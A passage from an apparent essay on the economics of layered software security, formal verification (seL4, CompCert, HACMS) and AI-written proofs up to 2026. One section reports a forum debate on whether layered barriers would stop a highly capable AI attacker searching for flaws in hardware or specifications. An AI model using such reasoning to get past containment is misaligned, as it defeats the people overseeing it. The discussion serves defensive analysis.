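| **Firmware supplier fixes its layer** | Firmware 45, kernel 25 | 20 each |

The first supplier to fix its layer spends 20 to lower the expected loss by 25. Its share of that gain is 12.5, so it loses 7.5 overall. The second supplier spends 20 to lower the expected loss by another 50, and its share is 25, so it gains 5. Neither supplier therefore wants to go first, but neither would regret its fix once both had made one. Both situations are stable, although each supplier is 17.5 better off when both layers are fixed.

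Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each supplier will fix its layer if it is confident enough that the other will too. A supplier that thinks the other will do so with probability q expects to gain 12.5(1 − q) + 25q from its own fix. This is more than 20 only if q is above 0.6, so a supplier that thinks the other has a 50% chance of fixing its layer will not fix its own.

A company that owned both layers would spend 40 to avoid an expected loss of 75. It would even pay for one fix alone, because it would keep the whole gain of 25. Two separate suppliers could get the same result by contract, but each would need to check that the other had done the work, for instance by running a checker on the other's proof.

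Two outcomes are stable only if the fix costs between 12.5 and 25. If it cost 10, each supplier would pay regardless of what the other did. If it cost 30, neither would pay, although together they would spend 60 to save 75. Losses that fall on outsiders weaken the incentive to pay. If a third of the loss fell on customers, each supplier's share of the gain from the second fix would be 16.7, so it would not pay 20 even if it were certain that the other supplier would pay. No promise between the suppliers would change that unless it also divided the cost differently or brought in money from customers.

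### Weakest link, total effort and best shot

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, describes such problems more generally. Reliability can depend on the sum of everyone's efforts or on the weakest, as with the city wall, and he calls these cases total effort and weakest link. He adds a third, best shot, in which it depends on the largest effort. If three suppliers put in efforts of 2, 5 and 9, the rules give very different results:

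| Rule | Reliability | If the laziest adds 1 | If the hardest-working adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 2 + 5 + 9 = 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best shot | 9 | 9 | 10 |

A stack follows the weakest-link rule if attackers always take the easiest route. No supplier then gains by working harder than the one that does the least, so each will tend to match it. Once they all put in the same effort, none has a reason to do more, or to do less as long as the effort is still worthwhile for each of them. As in the game with two suppliers, the same companies can settle at a low level of effort or a high one, up to the most that is worthwhile for the supplier with the least to gain.

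Under this rule, a supplier can't free ride the way a firm can on OpenSSL, because if it stops doing its own work, it becomes the weakest link and loses the benefit along with everyone else.

The best-shot model fits work that one person can do for everybody, such as finding and reporting a flaw or writing a proof tool that others can copy. It also fits defenses in which an attacker must breach every layer, because one strong layer is enough to stop the attack.

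The example with random failures falls between the total-effort and weakest-link rules. Improving a strong layer still helps, but it helps less when the other layers are weaker. Which rule applies matters to funders, because a grant to the most careful supplier in the stack achieves nothing under the weakest-link rule but may be the best use of the money under total effort.

### Attacks from the layer below

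Researchers have shown several times that an attacker can get around a layer without finding a mistake in it. Frank Piessens, a computer scientist at KU Leuven, uses the term "layer-below attacks" for attacks on one layer that exploit details of the layers beneath it. In a 2020 paper, he counts them among the most dangerous attacks in the history of computing. A buffer overflow is one example, because the attacker relies on how the compiler and the processor arrange memory, which a programmer can't see in the source code.

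Rowhammer works further down, in the memory chips. A chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and manufacturers have packed the cells so tightly that repeatedly accessing one row can disturb the charge in the next. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules and flipped bits in 110 of them. The following year researchers at Google used the effect to take control of a Linux kernel from an ordinary program. The program never wrote to the memory it changed, so the kernel's rules about which programs may write to which memory did not stop it.

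A proof about the kernel would not have stopped Rowhammer. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, point out that such proofs assume a memory cell changes only if something writes to it. Rowhammer breaks this assumption. The proof remains valid for a mathematical model of the machine, but the real machine behaves differently. Murray helped to verify seL4, so he had no professional reason to belittle proofs.

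Spectre, which researchers announced in January 2018, exploits the way processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched leaves traces in the cache. Another program may be able to detect those traces by measuring how long its own memory accesses take. Murray and van Oorschot use two lines of C to show the consequence for proofs:

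```c
if (i < ARRAY_LEN) {
    r = a[i]; }
```

This is the kind of length check that was missing in Heartbleed. In a simple model of the processor, the code provably affects only the parts of the cache where `i`, `r` and the array `a` belong. That is false on many real processors, because they may fetch `a[i]` before they finish comparing `i` with the length. A better model would include this early fetching, but the two researchers warn that the model may need to include another exotic processor feature the next year.

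Criminals seem to have made little use of Rowhammer or Spectre, probably because they have easier ways in. That fits the example with three routes, and it suggests that these hardware flaws do most firms little harm at present. It is weaker evidence that attackers would move down the stack if the upper layers were secure. Rowhammer and Spectre prove that attackers can exploit hardware, but no widely used system has upper layers secure enough to show how many would switch to it.

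### Bugs where verified code meets other code

Two sound components can also be insecure together. Basin and Capkun write that when systems interact, the assumptions of one must match the guarantees of the other. For example, a kernel's developers may assume that a device never writes to certain memory, even though the device's maker hasn't guaranteed this. Basin and Capkun add that economics and availability often dictate which components a manufacturer combines, especially for hardware.

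In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington measured how much goes wrong at such boundaries. They studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems built by research groups. A distributed system runs on several computers and has to keep its data consistent even if some of them fail. The team read and tested the code, mainly the parts that the proofs relied on but nobody had proved correct.

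They found 16 bugs. Some could crash a server, and others could return wrong answers or lose data.

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the proved part to the network, the disk and other programs | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

Several of the 11 bugs came from assumptions about the operating system or network. In one case, the system would violate its data consistency rules if the network delivered the same message twice. The bugs in the verification tools were more worrying, because a tool could report an incorrect program as verified.

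The team found no errors in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, so the proofs worked as intended. The remaining bugs were in a small part of the code where engineers could look for them. The team then built a testing tool for that part that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The three systems were research prototypes with few users, and years of ordinary use would probably have exposed some of the bugs in the connecting code.

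### What the Wi-Fi proof left out

In October 2017, Piessens and his colleague Mathy Vanhoef published KRACK, an attack that exploited a weakness in WPA2, the standard that nearly all protected Wi-Fi networks used. When a phone joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a key. Other researchers had proved in 2005 that this exchange keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity.

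Both results still hold, but the proof did not cover the moment when a device starts using the key. Radio messages often get lost, so the standard lets the access point resend one of them, and many devices responded by installing the same key again. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat for the encryption to be secure. An attacker within radio range could trigger the reset and then decrypt some of the traffic.

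Almost every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some version of the attack, including devices that followed the standard exactly. Manufacturers could fix the flaw with a software update that stopped a device from installing the same key twice. No layer below the protocol had failed. People had treated a proof about the key exchange as a proof of Wi-Fi security.

The developers of seL4 had a similar experience in 2012, when they finished a proof that the kernel keeps isolated programs from passing information to each other. They warned in their paper that the proof could miss a channel through some part of the processor that the kernel never reads. According to Murray and van Oorschot, Anna Lyons found such a channel within a month, on the same type of processor the team had used for the proof. The kernel did not clear a small piece of processor state when it switched between programs, so one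 program could have used that state to signal to another. The team then searched for similar gaps with a new proof based on a detailed model of the processor's instructions.

Sometimes a proof is about a system that nobody uses. In 2018 Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson analysed WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. They added a message to the protocol so that they could study two of its phases separately with standard methods, and they proved the altered version secure. Murray and van Oorschot ask whether the extra message stops a real attack or only makes the proof easier, and observe that the proof can't show which. Anyone who wants to rely on the proof has to accept a slower connection. Murray and van Oorschot borrow the term "dangling proof" for a proof about a version that nobody has built.

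### Few people are paid to check the assumptions

The operator of a system can check some of a proof's assumptions, such as whether certain interrupts are off. Checking that a processor behaves as its manual describes, or that an attacker can't measure time precisely, is much harder. Murray and van Oorschot describe a proof about the isolation of programs on Arm processors that relies on a processor model of about 7,000 lines. Arm's manual deliberately leaves some behaviour undefined, and in those cases the model almost certainly differs from every real processor. They think the differences don't undermine this particular proof, but they had to read the model closely to determine that.

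Most buyers could not work out what seL4's proofs guarantee. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal verification, said he needed about a week to understand its main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. In February 2018, more than 8,300 web pages mentioned seL4 along with words like "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own website explained why the proofs do not justify such claims.

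A supplier can profit from this confusion. Calling a product "verified" helps to sell it and protects the manager who bought it if something goes wrong, whether or not the assumptions hold where the product runs. Meanwhile, users are left with the drawbacks of any changes the developers made for the sake of the proof. The new scheduler in seL4, for example, removed one way of leaking information but may have created others based on timing.

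It is also unclear how much a proof is worth after one of its assumptions has failed. Murray and van Oorschot expect it to keep some value, but know of no way to measure how much. They quote Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of seL4, saying that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and leaves people to examine the rest. That reduces the work for anyone who does so, but Murray and van Oorschot say few people outside certification laboratories have any incentive to. In the example with two suppliers, both companies would benefit from a check that the kernel's assumptions match the firmware, but the check isn't part of either company's product.

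## The case that improving a single layer pays

In the example with three layers, an attacker needed only one of them to fail. With other layers, an attacker has to get through all of them in turn. To read the messages on a phone, he may have to take over the browser and then escape from its sandbox, which limits what the browser can reach. The series of flaws he needs is called an exploit chain.

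Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting past each of two barriers, and the two chances are independent. The whole attack then has a 20% × 20%, or 4%, chance of success. Halving the attacker's chance at either barrier halves the total to 2%, and making either barrier perfect lowers it to zero.

If an attacker gets through two barriers with probabilities p₁ and p₂, lowering p₁ by a small amount d lowers the chance of getting through both by d × p₂. An improvement to one barrier is therefore worth most when the other is weak, so its maker has no reason to wait for the other to improve. Suppliers in the three-layer example did have a reason to wait for each other, because a fix was worth most once the other layers were already strong.

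### Barriers with a shared foundation

This calculation fails if one flaw can defeat both barriers. The browser and its sandbox usually rely on the same kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can bypass both. If he has a 5% chance of gaining that control by attacking the kernel directly, his total chance of success is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04, or 8.8%.

| Change | Attacker's chance of success |
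|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Halve his chance at one barrier | 6.9% |
| Make one barrier perfect | 5% |
| Halve his chance against the kernel | 6.4% |
| Make the kernel perfect | 4% |

Even a perfect sandbox can't lower the risk below 5%, because the kernel remains a way around it.

Android has a small hypervisor called pKVM, which is meant to keep virtual machines separate from the rest of the phone even if the main kernel fails. Help Net Security's *Android's March 2026 security patch fixes over 100 flaws* (2026) lists five critical flaws in pKVM. But an attacker needed high system privileges to exploit even the most severe of that month's kernel-level flaws, and would first have had to breach other barriers to get them.

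The processor is a shared foundation too. *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy* (Heiser, 2019) reports that current Intel and Arm processors hold some internal state that software cannot reset. A kernel may therefore be unable to prevent every leak of the kind Anna Lyons found in seL4.

Differences in skill between attackers also matter. Suppose a tenth of them have a 90% chance of getting through each barrier and the rest have about a 12% chance. The average at each barrier is still 20%, but 9.4% of attackers get through both, more than twice the 4% that multiplying the averages gives.

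### A helicopter with a hostile camera

The best-known test of a strong barrier comes from HACMS, the DARPA programme that put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. As *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes, a Red Team of professional testers first had six weeks with the unmodified vehicles, their documents and their source code. The testers found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle and took over a small quadcopter in flight. Boeing's engineers were confident, according to DARPA, that the helicopter was immune, but the testers quickly reached its flight-control computer.

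*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer in stages. The engineers first moved all its software into one virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, because an attacker inside that machine could still reach everything. They then divided the software into separate parts with narrow channels between them. They rewrote the communication, encryption and mission control parts in a language that rules out memory errors, and left the camera software on ordinary Linux, which they expected to contain flaws.

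For the next test, the Red Team again had six weeks and all the source code, but they also started with administrator access to the Linux part, as if they had already broken into it. They could destroy the camera software, but they could not break out of the Linux part or disturb the flight. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a maintenance USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attack disabled some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely and the pilot never touched the controls.

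DARPA's account says the new code foiled every attempt on the helicopter. The Red Team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more guarded. It credits the programme with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but says vulnerabilities remained in the vehicles. An aircraft could leave the area its software was meant to keep it in, because the specification did not match what people wanted. A ground vehicle could crash into obstacles because its software had a poor model of how fast it could brake. Some users also misunderstood what the verification tools guaranteed and built insecure systems with them. Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which DARPA had excluded from the programme early on.

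The programme also assumed correct hardware and excluded attackers with physical access. Within those limits, the result is strong evidence, because the testers started past the first barrier and knew how the second one worked. It doesn't show how much seL4 contributed by itself, because that would have required testing another helicopter with its software divided the same way but running on an unverified hypervisor.

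The idea has spread somewhat. DARPA (2025) says the tools have passed to parts of the US government and to defence and commercial firms.

### Testing a verified compiler with random programs

DARPA funded HACMS partly because two verified programs, seL4 and CompCert, already existed. CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy wrote and proved correct at the French research institute INRIA. A compiler error can introduce a vulnerability into a program whose source code has none.

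In 2011, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah published the results of testing CompCert and other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random but valid C programs. Each program prints a number that summarises its results. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If they differed, at least one compiler had produced wrong code, so the researchers didn't have to work out the right answer in advance.

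The researchers reported 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert's errors were in its model of the hardware and in its front end, which reads the source code and which Leroy had not yet verified. The researchers spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no mistranslations caused by its middle stages, although the middle stages of every other compiler caused some.

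The same tool found errors in unverified code and none in verified code that did the same job. This is close to a controlled comparison, although random tests can't prove that no errors remain. The errors found in CompCert were in code or assumptions that the proof didn't cover, as were most of those that Fonseca and his colleagues later found in verified distributed systems.

CompCert took about three person-years, far less than seL4. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons. A compiler's specification is short, because the compiled program has to behave as the source code does. A compiler also works in separate stages, so Leroy could prove each stage correct independently. The drawback for users is that programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC at a common optimisation setting.

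A verified compiler is not a barrier, because it does not stop attacks on flaws that the programmer wrote. It would probably prevent few break-ins at the online shop, because attackers can choose from many ordinary programming errors. It is more useful in an aircraft, where engineers have already removed most of those errors from the source code.

### Memory safety in Android

Google began prioritising memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. It left most of the old C and C++ in place and kept repairing it. New low-level code increasingly used Rust, and much of the other new code was in Java and Kotlin. Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android then fell sharply.

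| Year | Share of Android vulnerabilities due to memory safety | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 35% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 |
| 2025 | below 20% | – |

The first two numbers come from Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), and LWN's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13 (Google security blog)* quotes the shares for those years. Google (2024) estimated the 2024 figure of 36 from 27 cases up to September. The latest share comes from Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025).

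This improvement came even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google explains that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new and recently changed code, and that engineers gradually find and fix those in old code. If the average vulnerability lasts λ years, a share of e^(−t/λ) remains after t years. For Android and the Chromium browser, λ is about 2.5 years, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. A broader study of open-source software implies a factor of 3.4 for code of the same age.

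Suppose programmers add 100 vulnerabilities a year and each lasts 2.5 years on average. The system will settle at about 250 vulnerabilities. If programmers stop adding any, only 34 will be left after five years, even if nobody rewrites the old code. Rewriting all of it would cost much more, and most of the effort would go into code with few flaws left.

A few flaws last much longer. At the broader study's rate, about 3% would survive for 14 years, the time between the first vulnerable PHP release and the discovery of a way to attack it. The estimates also cover only flaws that somebody has found, so old code will seem safer than it is if researchers mostly search new code.

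Google admits that correlation does not prove causation, and it improved its testing tools and memory defences over the same years. But it argues that other projects adopted similar measures without such a change in their vulnerabilities. The comparison between languages supports Google's view. By late 2025, engineers had found one memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and they found it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. An estimate from one case is very rough, but at the C and C++ rate, five million lines would have contained about 5,000 vulnerabilities.

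The one Rust vulnerability, a buffer overflow in an image library, is also a small example of successive barriers. Android's memory allocator, the code that hands out memory to programs, places forbidden pages next to large blocks. An overflow would have hit one of these pages and crashed the program before an attacker could use it.

Writing in Rust, a safer language than C++, did not slow Google's programmers down. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Teams may have chosen Rust for easier jobs, though he compares changes of similar size by largely the same group of engineers. A participant in the forum debate had guessed that serious security would at least double the cost of a first product. Using a safer language doesn't seem to add that much, though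 mathematical proof may.

Other vulnerabilities did not decline in the same way. The table implies about 70 in 2019, 158 in 2022 and 114 in 2024. Android grew over this period, and researchers may have looked harder for other flaws as memory errors became rare. But the other flaws were usually less useful to attackers. A memory error can give an attacker control of a whole program, while a mistake in a permission check usually exposes one kind of data. In 2022, memory-safety errors made up just over a third of Android's published vulnerabilities but 86% of the critical ones. They also made up 78% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have used in the preceding few years.

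### Memory tags in Apple's phones

Replacing programming languages takes years, and much of an iPhone's code is still in C and related languages. In September 2025 Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement, which checks memory accesses as old code runs. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* describes it as protecting the iPhone 17 series and the iPhone Air against spyware.

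The system builds on an Arm technique called memory tagging. The processor divides memory into 16-byte blocks, each with a tag from 0 to 15. A pointer also carries a tag, in bits the address doesn't need, and the processor stops the program if the two tags differ. Apple's allocator gives neighbouring pieces of data different tags, so a copy that runs past the end of one piece fails when it reaches the next. It also changes the tag when a program releases memory, so old pointers to that memory no longer work. Pointers keep their normal size, so Apple avoided the changes to existing code that CHERI's larger pointers can require.

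An attacker who guesses a tag has about a 1 in 16 chance of being right, and a wrong guess crashes the program and may reveal the attack, so it is better to find out the tag first. In 2024, researchers in South Korea and the United States did this on a Google phone that used Arm's original technique. Their attack, TikTag, exploited speculative execution, which also made Spectre possible, and revealed tags within four seconds more than 95% of the time. Apple says it designed its version to prevent such leaks.

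Apple's researchers tried to adapt real exploit chains from earlier years to the new phones. They report that none of the chains worked, and that the few memory errors they could still trigger were too unreliable to be useful. Apple chose the attacks and judged the results itself. Old chains are also a limited test, because a spyware company designing an attack for the new phones would look for flaws that can be exploited on those phones.

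### Whether attackers moved elsewhere

Better phone security does little for society if attackers break into something else instead. Google's threat researchers counted 98 "zero-days" (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available) in 2023 and 75 in 2024. Zero-days in browsers fell from 17 to 11 and in mobile devices from 17 to 9, while the share in business products such as firewalls rose from 37% to 44%.

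The number of zero-days in business products fell slightly, from about 36 to 33. Their share rose only because the number in other products fell more, so the higher share is weak evidence of displacement. In 2025 the researchers counted 43 zero-days in business products, which fits displacement better, but the number in mobile devices also rose, to 15. Such small numbers vary a lot from year to year, and they leave out undetected attacks.

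Rising prices for exploits also suggest that attacks on phones have become harder to develop. In 2019 Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits for government customers, offered up to $3 million for the best attacks on iPhones or Android phones. By 2024 it was offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhones and up to $5 million for Android. However, rising demand from governments would also push prices up. These are advertised offers, and actual sales are secret. The offers also predate Apple's memory tags, so they can only reflect earlier defences.

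Attackers may also move to another layer of the same phone. According to BGR, Google has seen growing interest in modems from attackers and researchers. A modem runs its own software, so protections in the phone's operating system do not cover it. Google's security researchers had already run their own code on Pixel modems over the internet. For the Pixel 10, Google used Rust to rewrite the part of the modem software that reads responses from DNS, the internet's address system.

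The benefit of securing one layer depends on whom attackers target next. If thieves give up on a browser and attack a hospital's firewall, the browser's users are safer but the hospital is worse off. The browser's maker then gains more from the repair than society does, which is the reverse of the usual externality. If the thieves turn to the modem in the same phone, the user is safer only to the extent that the modem is harder to attack than the browser was.

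### Layered defence against a very capable attacker

Two participants in the forum debate disagreed about whether layers would hold against a highly capable AI. One, a programming researcher, thought they increasingly would, because an attacker who takes over one application can no longer always take over the whole machine. SELinux, a set of access rules built into Linux, may restrict even an attacker with administrator rights.

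The second, who had worked full time in security for about 25 years, replied that skilled human testers with enough time almost always get in. In his experience, the improvements of the past decade or two had made attacks take more effort but had not lowered a determined attacker's chance of success. SELinux runs inside the same large kernel it is supposed to guard, so one kernel flaw defeats both. Many administrators switch it off because it is inconvenient. Someone who wants the contents of a database may only need to break into the database program, which makes the other barriers irrelevant.

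He distinguished barriers that delay an attacker from barriers that stop him. Delay helps when defenders can react in time, which a fast AI might not allow. An AI that is good at finding flaws would probably also find one in each barrier. Repeated attempts increase the attacker's chance of getting through. If each independent attempt has a 4% chance of success, 50 attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. Halving one barrier's failure rate lowers that to 64%, but with 200 attempts it rises to 98%.

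His argument is strong for ordinary systems, where every barrier has flaws, such as a password an administrator left in an unprotected file. It is weaker for a barrier without an exploitable flaw, because the two-hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. The HACMS helicopter came much closer to having such a barrier than a Linux server does, because it relied on a small kernel with a proof. But the proof covers only what was modelled, and an AI could search for flaws in the hardware or the specification. Six weeks of testing by a few people is weak evidence of how long that search would take.

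Other participants had more modest hopes. One imagined an AI that was better than people at writing and attacking software but still clumsy in the physical world. Secure computers would deprive it of its main advantage, and it would need time to develop others. Another thought security could only give people time to solve the underlying problem. On either view, one good barrier is worth having even if it eventually fails, provided people use the delay.

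### When one layer is worth fixing

A rough estimate of a repair's benefit needs three numbers. Let s be the share of losses that come from one class of flaw, b the share of those losses the repair blocks, and r the share of blocked attacks that succeed by another route. Total losses then fall by a fraction s × b × (1 − r).

A single layer is worth fixing when one class of flaw dominates. Suppose memory errors cause 78% of losses, a repair blocks 90% of them, and half of the blocked attackers find another way in. Losses would fall by 35%. If memory errors caused only 10% of losses, the same repair would reduce losses by 4.5%. The 78% is memory errors' share of exploited vulnerabilities on Android, and their share of losses may differ. For the insurer that traced 85% of its losses to people who believed a fraudulent request, a perfect defence against memory errors could prevent at most 15%.

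Separate barriers keep r low because an attacker who fails at one can't go around it. The helicopter had such barriers, but an attacker can go straight to the online shop's application.

Somebody also has to pay for the repair, and finding a payer is easier when one company owns several layers, as Apple does. Google controls much of Android, but other companies make most of the phones and many of the components. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* says that low-level code from suppliers contains many memory errors, and that each supplier's modifications make those errors more expensive to repair.

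Android's March 2026 update fixed only one flaw that attackers were known to be using, a memory error in a display component from the chip maker Qualcomm. According to Infostart's *Ha ezt elolvassa, azonnal frissíti az okostelefonját* (2026), Qualcomm learned of the flaw on 18 December and told its customers on 2 February. Google's Pixel phones got the fix as soon as it was released in March, while owners of other brands had to wait for their manufacturers.

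## Whether AI makes correct software cheap enough

Somebody has to pay for repairs like these, and at seL4's cost per line, proving a large component correct would cost far more than most companies could justify. One participant in the forum debate did the sum for the Linux kernel, which has about 40 million lines:

40,000,000 lines × $400 per line = $16 billion

The same multiplication gives $100 billion for the 250 million lines at the core of a complete Linux system. It gives $200 trillion for all the world's software, if there are 500 billion lines. The participant called the method extremely naive. Another participant asked whether the price still applied now that AI systems can solve open problems in mathematics, since they might also be able to write the proofs.

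### Why the estimate is unreliable

The calculation assumes that a line of Linux would cost as much to prove as a line of seL4. Heiser's rule that effort grows with the square of the specification's size suggests a line of Linux would cost far more. Linux has about 4,600 times as many lines as the early version of seL4. If its specification were also 4,600 times as long, the proof would cost 21 million times as much, or more than $70 trillion. Engineers could avoid most of that increase by dividing the kernel into parts and proving each separately, but Linux's developers did not design it for that.

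Linux would cost less, about $5 billion, at the $127 a line that seL4's developers expect for a second, similar kernel. Trustworthy Systems thought repeating the whole seL4 project would take less than 10 person-years, compared with the 25 it counted for the original. The cost would also be lower for a single computer, because much of Linux is device drivers and any one computer uses only a few of them. If a server needed 2 million lines, they would cost $800 million at $400 a line.

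The $16 billion would also pay for a proof of only one version of Linux, which changes constantly. Even a perfect proof would leave Unix's permissive access rules in place. One participant therefore thought it better to add the network software, drivers and encryption library that seL4 lacks, which would be enough for many simple connected devices.

### What optimists and sceptics expect

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark argued in 2023 that AI tools for formal verification would soon make it feasible to build powerful AI systems that provably meet human requirements. Martin Kleppmann of Cambridge, in *Prediction* (2025), expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering.

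He sums up his reasons in *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*. AI systems may soon write proofs without human help, which would make proofs vastly cheaper. Programmers lose much of the time AI saves them when they have to review its code by hand, but a proof would let them use the code without reading it. Language models often produce plausible nonsense, and a mistake in a program can go unnoticed for years, but a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so a failed attempt at a proof wastes only computing time.

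Leonardo de Moura created Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that most AI companies working on proofs now use. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he expects specification to become engineers' main work. He thinks writing a specification is usually easier than writing fast code, partly because a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as one. For example, a programmer could specify a search with a program that reads every entry in a list in order. An AI system could then write a faster search and prove that it always gives the same answer as the slow one.

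Galois, which sells formal verification, argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that relying on patches is hopeless, because attackers need only one flaw that defenders have missed. Both Galois and de Moura, who leads the development of Lean, would benefit if their forecasts persuaded people.

Sceptics reply that somebody still has to decide what the software should do. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, agrees and adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use an application. Sceptics also expect AI to write new code faster than anyone can prove it correct. The code-hosting service GitHub began a tenfold expansion of its capacity in October 2025, and by February 2026 it was planning for thirtyfold growth. If the amount of code grows tenfold while the cost of proving each line falls to a tenth, the total cost stays the same.

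The growth in code matters less for the lower layers, because ten thousand new applications can run on the same kernel and libraries. The dispute about those layers is mostly over whether AI can handle such code and what people still have to do.

### What AI had proved by November 2026

The largest result covers 123 open-source libraries that Google tests through its OSS-Fuzz service. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how researchers from Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the libraries' compiled code. They also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library, compared with about 200,000 for seL4's original proof.

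The length of a proof is a poor measure of achievement, because machine-written proofs can be very repetitive and compiled code has many more steps than source code. Proving security properties is also a smaller task than proving that a library does everything it should. For example, a compression library that never writes outside its memory could still corrupt every file. But proofs about compiled code remove the need to trust the compiler.

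Google DeepMind used its system AlphaProof Code to study one library in more depth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The library is the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, as compiled for Arm processors. AI agents first described in Lean how the processor's instructions and a Linux process behave. They then wrote 1.2 million lines about the encryption itself and another 5.3 million to show that the compiled instructions carry it out. They referred 1% of the code to people for review. The result depends on the agents having described the processor correctly, and it doesn't cover the rest of the app or the phone.

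Several smaller projects give a better idea of how much human work AI saves:

| Project | Human work with AI | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about Move, a language for financial contracts | 27 working days | 5–6 months |
| Translation of 1,276 textbook statements into Lean, with proofs | about 2 days of manual proof, plus building the tools | 2.75 person-years |
| Encryption and network software in the language Ada/SPARK | 1/20 to 1/40 of the supervision cost | – |

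The Move figures come from Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, and imply a speed-up of four or five times. People still had to devise the new proof strategies, and working out how to handle function calls took two days. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes the textbook project, in which AI models translated 97% of the statements without human help. People then solved six very hard ones, and the models completed the rest. No one had to write specifications, because a tool generated them from the original statements.

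The Ada/SPARK figure comes from *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026). The tools checked 49,280 conditions, but for most of the software these checks showed only that the code would not fail while running. Philipp proved that the code gives correct results for selected encryption routines, but not for the rest of the software. The proof tool also missed some defects, which he resolved with ordinary tests and human review.

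All three comparisons rely on estimates of what the work would have cost without AI. If the savings of 4 to 40 times applied to Linux, the $16 billion would fall to between $400 million and $4 billion, not counting the cost of computing. They may not apply, because a kernel is harder to prove correct than most of this software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) notes that the usual tests of AI provers leave out concurrency, in which several tasks run at once, and detailed reasoning about shared memory. A proof of a kernel has to handle both. *ProofCoder* (2026) reports that even on the programs the tests include, the best system completed 60% of the proofs, up from 47% for its predecessor, at about half the cost.

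Claude has also helped to prove part of a compiler correct. Human experts had spent several months on a 4,200-line proof about one way of transforming programs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a proof of about 6,000 lines for a different transformation. The researchers guided Claude and reviewed the result, but wrote none of the proof. The main theorem applies only to programs that eventually stop, so it does not cover a web server that runs indefinitely.

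### A proved compression library under attack

The compression library zlib is the best example of what such a proof leaves open. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude rewrite it in Lean with little human guidance, and the new version passed the old library's tests. De Moura gives the main theorem, which in simplified form is:

decompress(compress(data)) = data, for any data smaller than 1 gigabyte

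Claude chose the size limit because it made the proof easier, and the Lean FRO later replaced it with a limit that the user sets. The equation is a weak specification by itself, because two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The old tests rule out such functions here, but anyone relying on the theorem needs to know that the tests are necessary.

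kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a serious attempt to break the new library. The researcher removed the theorems and documentation, so that they would not discourage the attacker, and told Claude to look for flaws. Sixteen programs fed the library random and malformed files for about 19 hours, more than 105 million times in all. They found no memory errors in the library's Lean code. This is partly because Lean is a memory-safe language, so the theorems don't deserve all the credit.

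The attack did uncover two flaws outside the proof. No theorems covered the part of the library that reads ZIP archives, and a 156-byte file labelled as containing exabytes of data made it run out of memory and crash. The second flaw was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++ and used by every Lean program. Flaws had also been found in the unproved parts of CompCert 15 years earlier.

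The proof checker can have flaws too. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits shows how it exploited a bug to make Lean accept an invalid proof. Lean's developers have fixed that bug. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says AI agents are very good at finding such vulnerabilities, so Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under heavy human supervision. The compiler and runtime could still introduce errors into this checker, so the developers made a second version in Rust. An invalid proof would probably have to exploit a different bug in each version to get past both.

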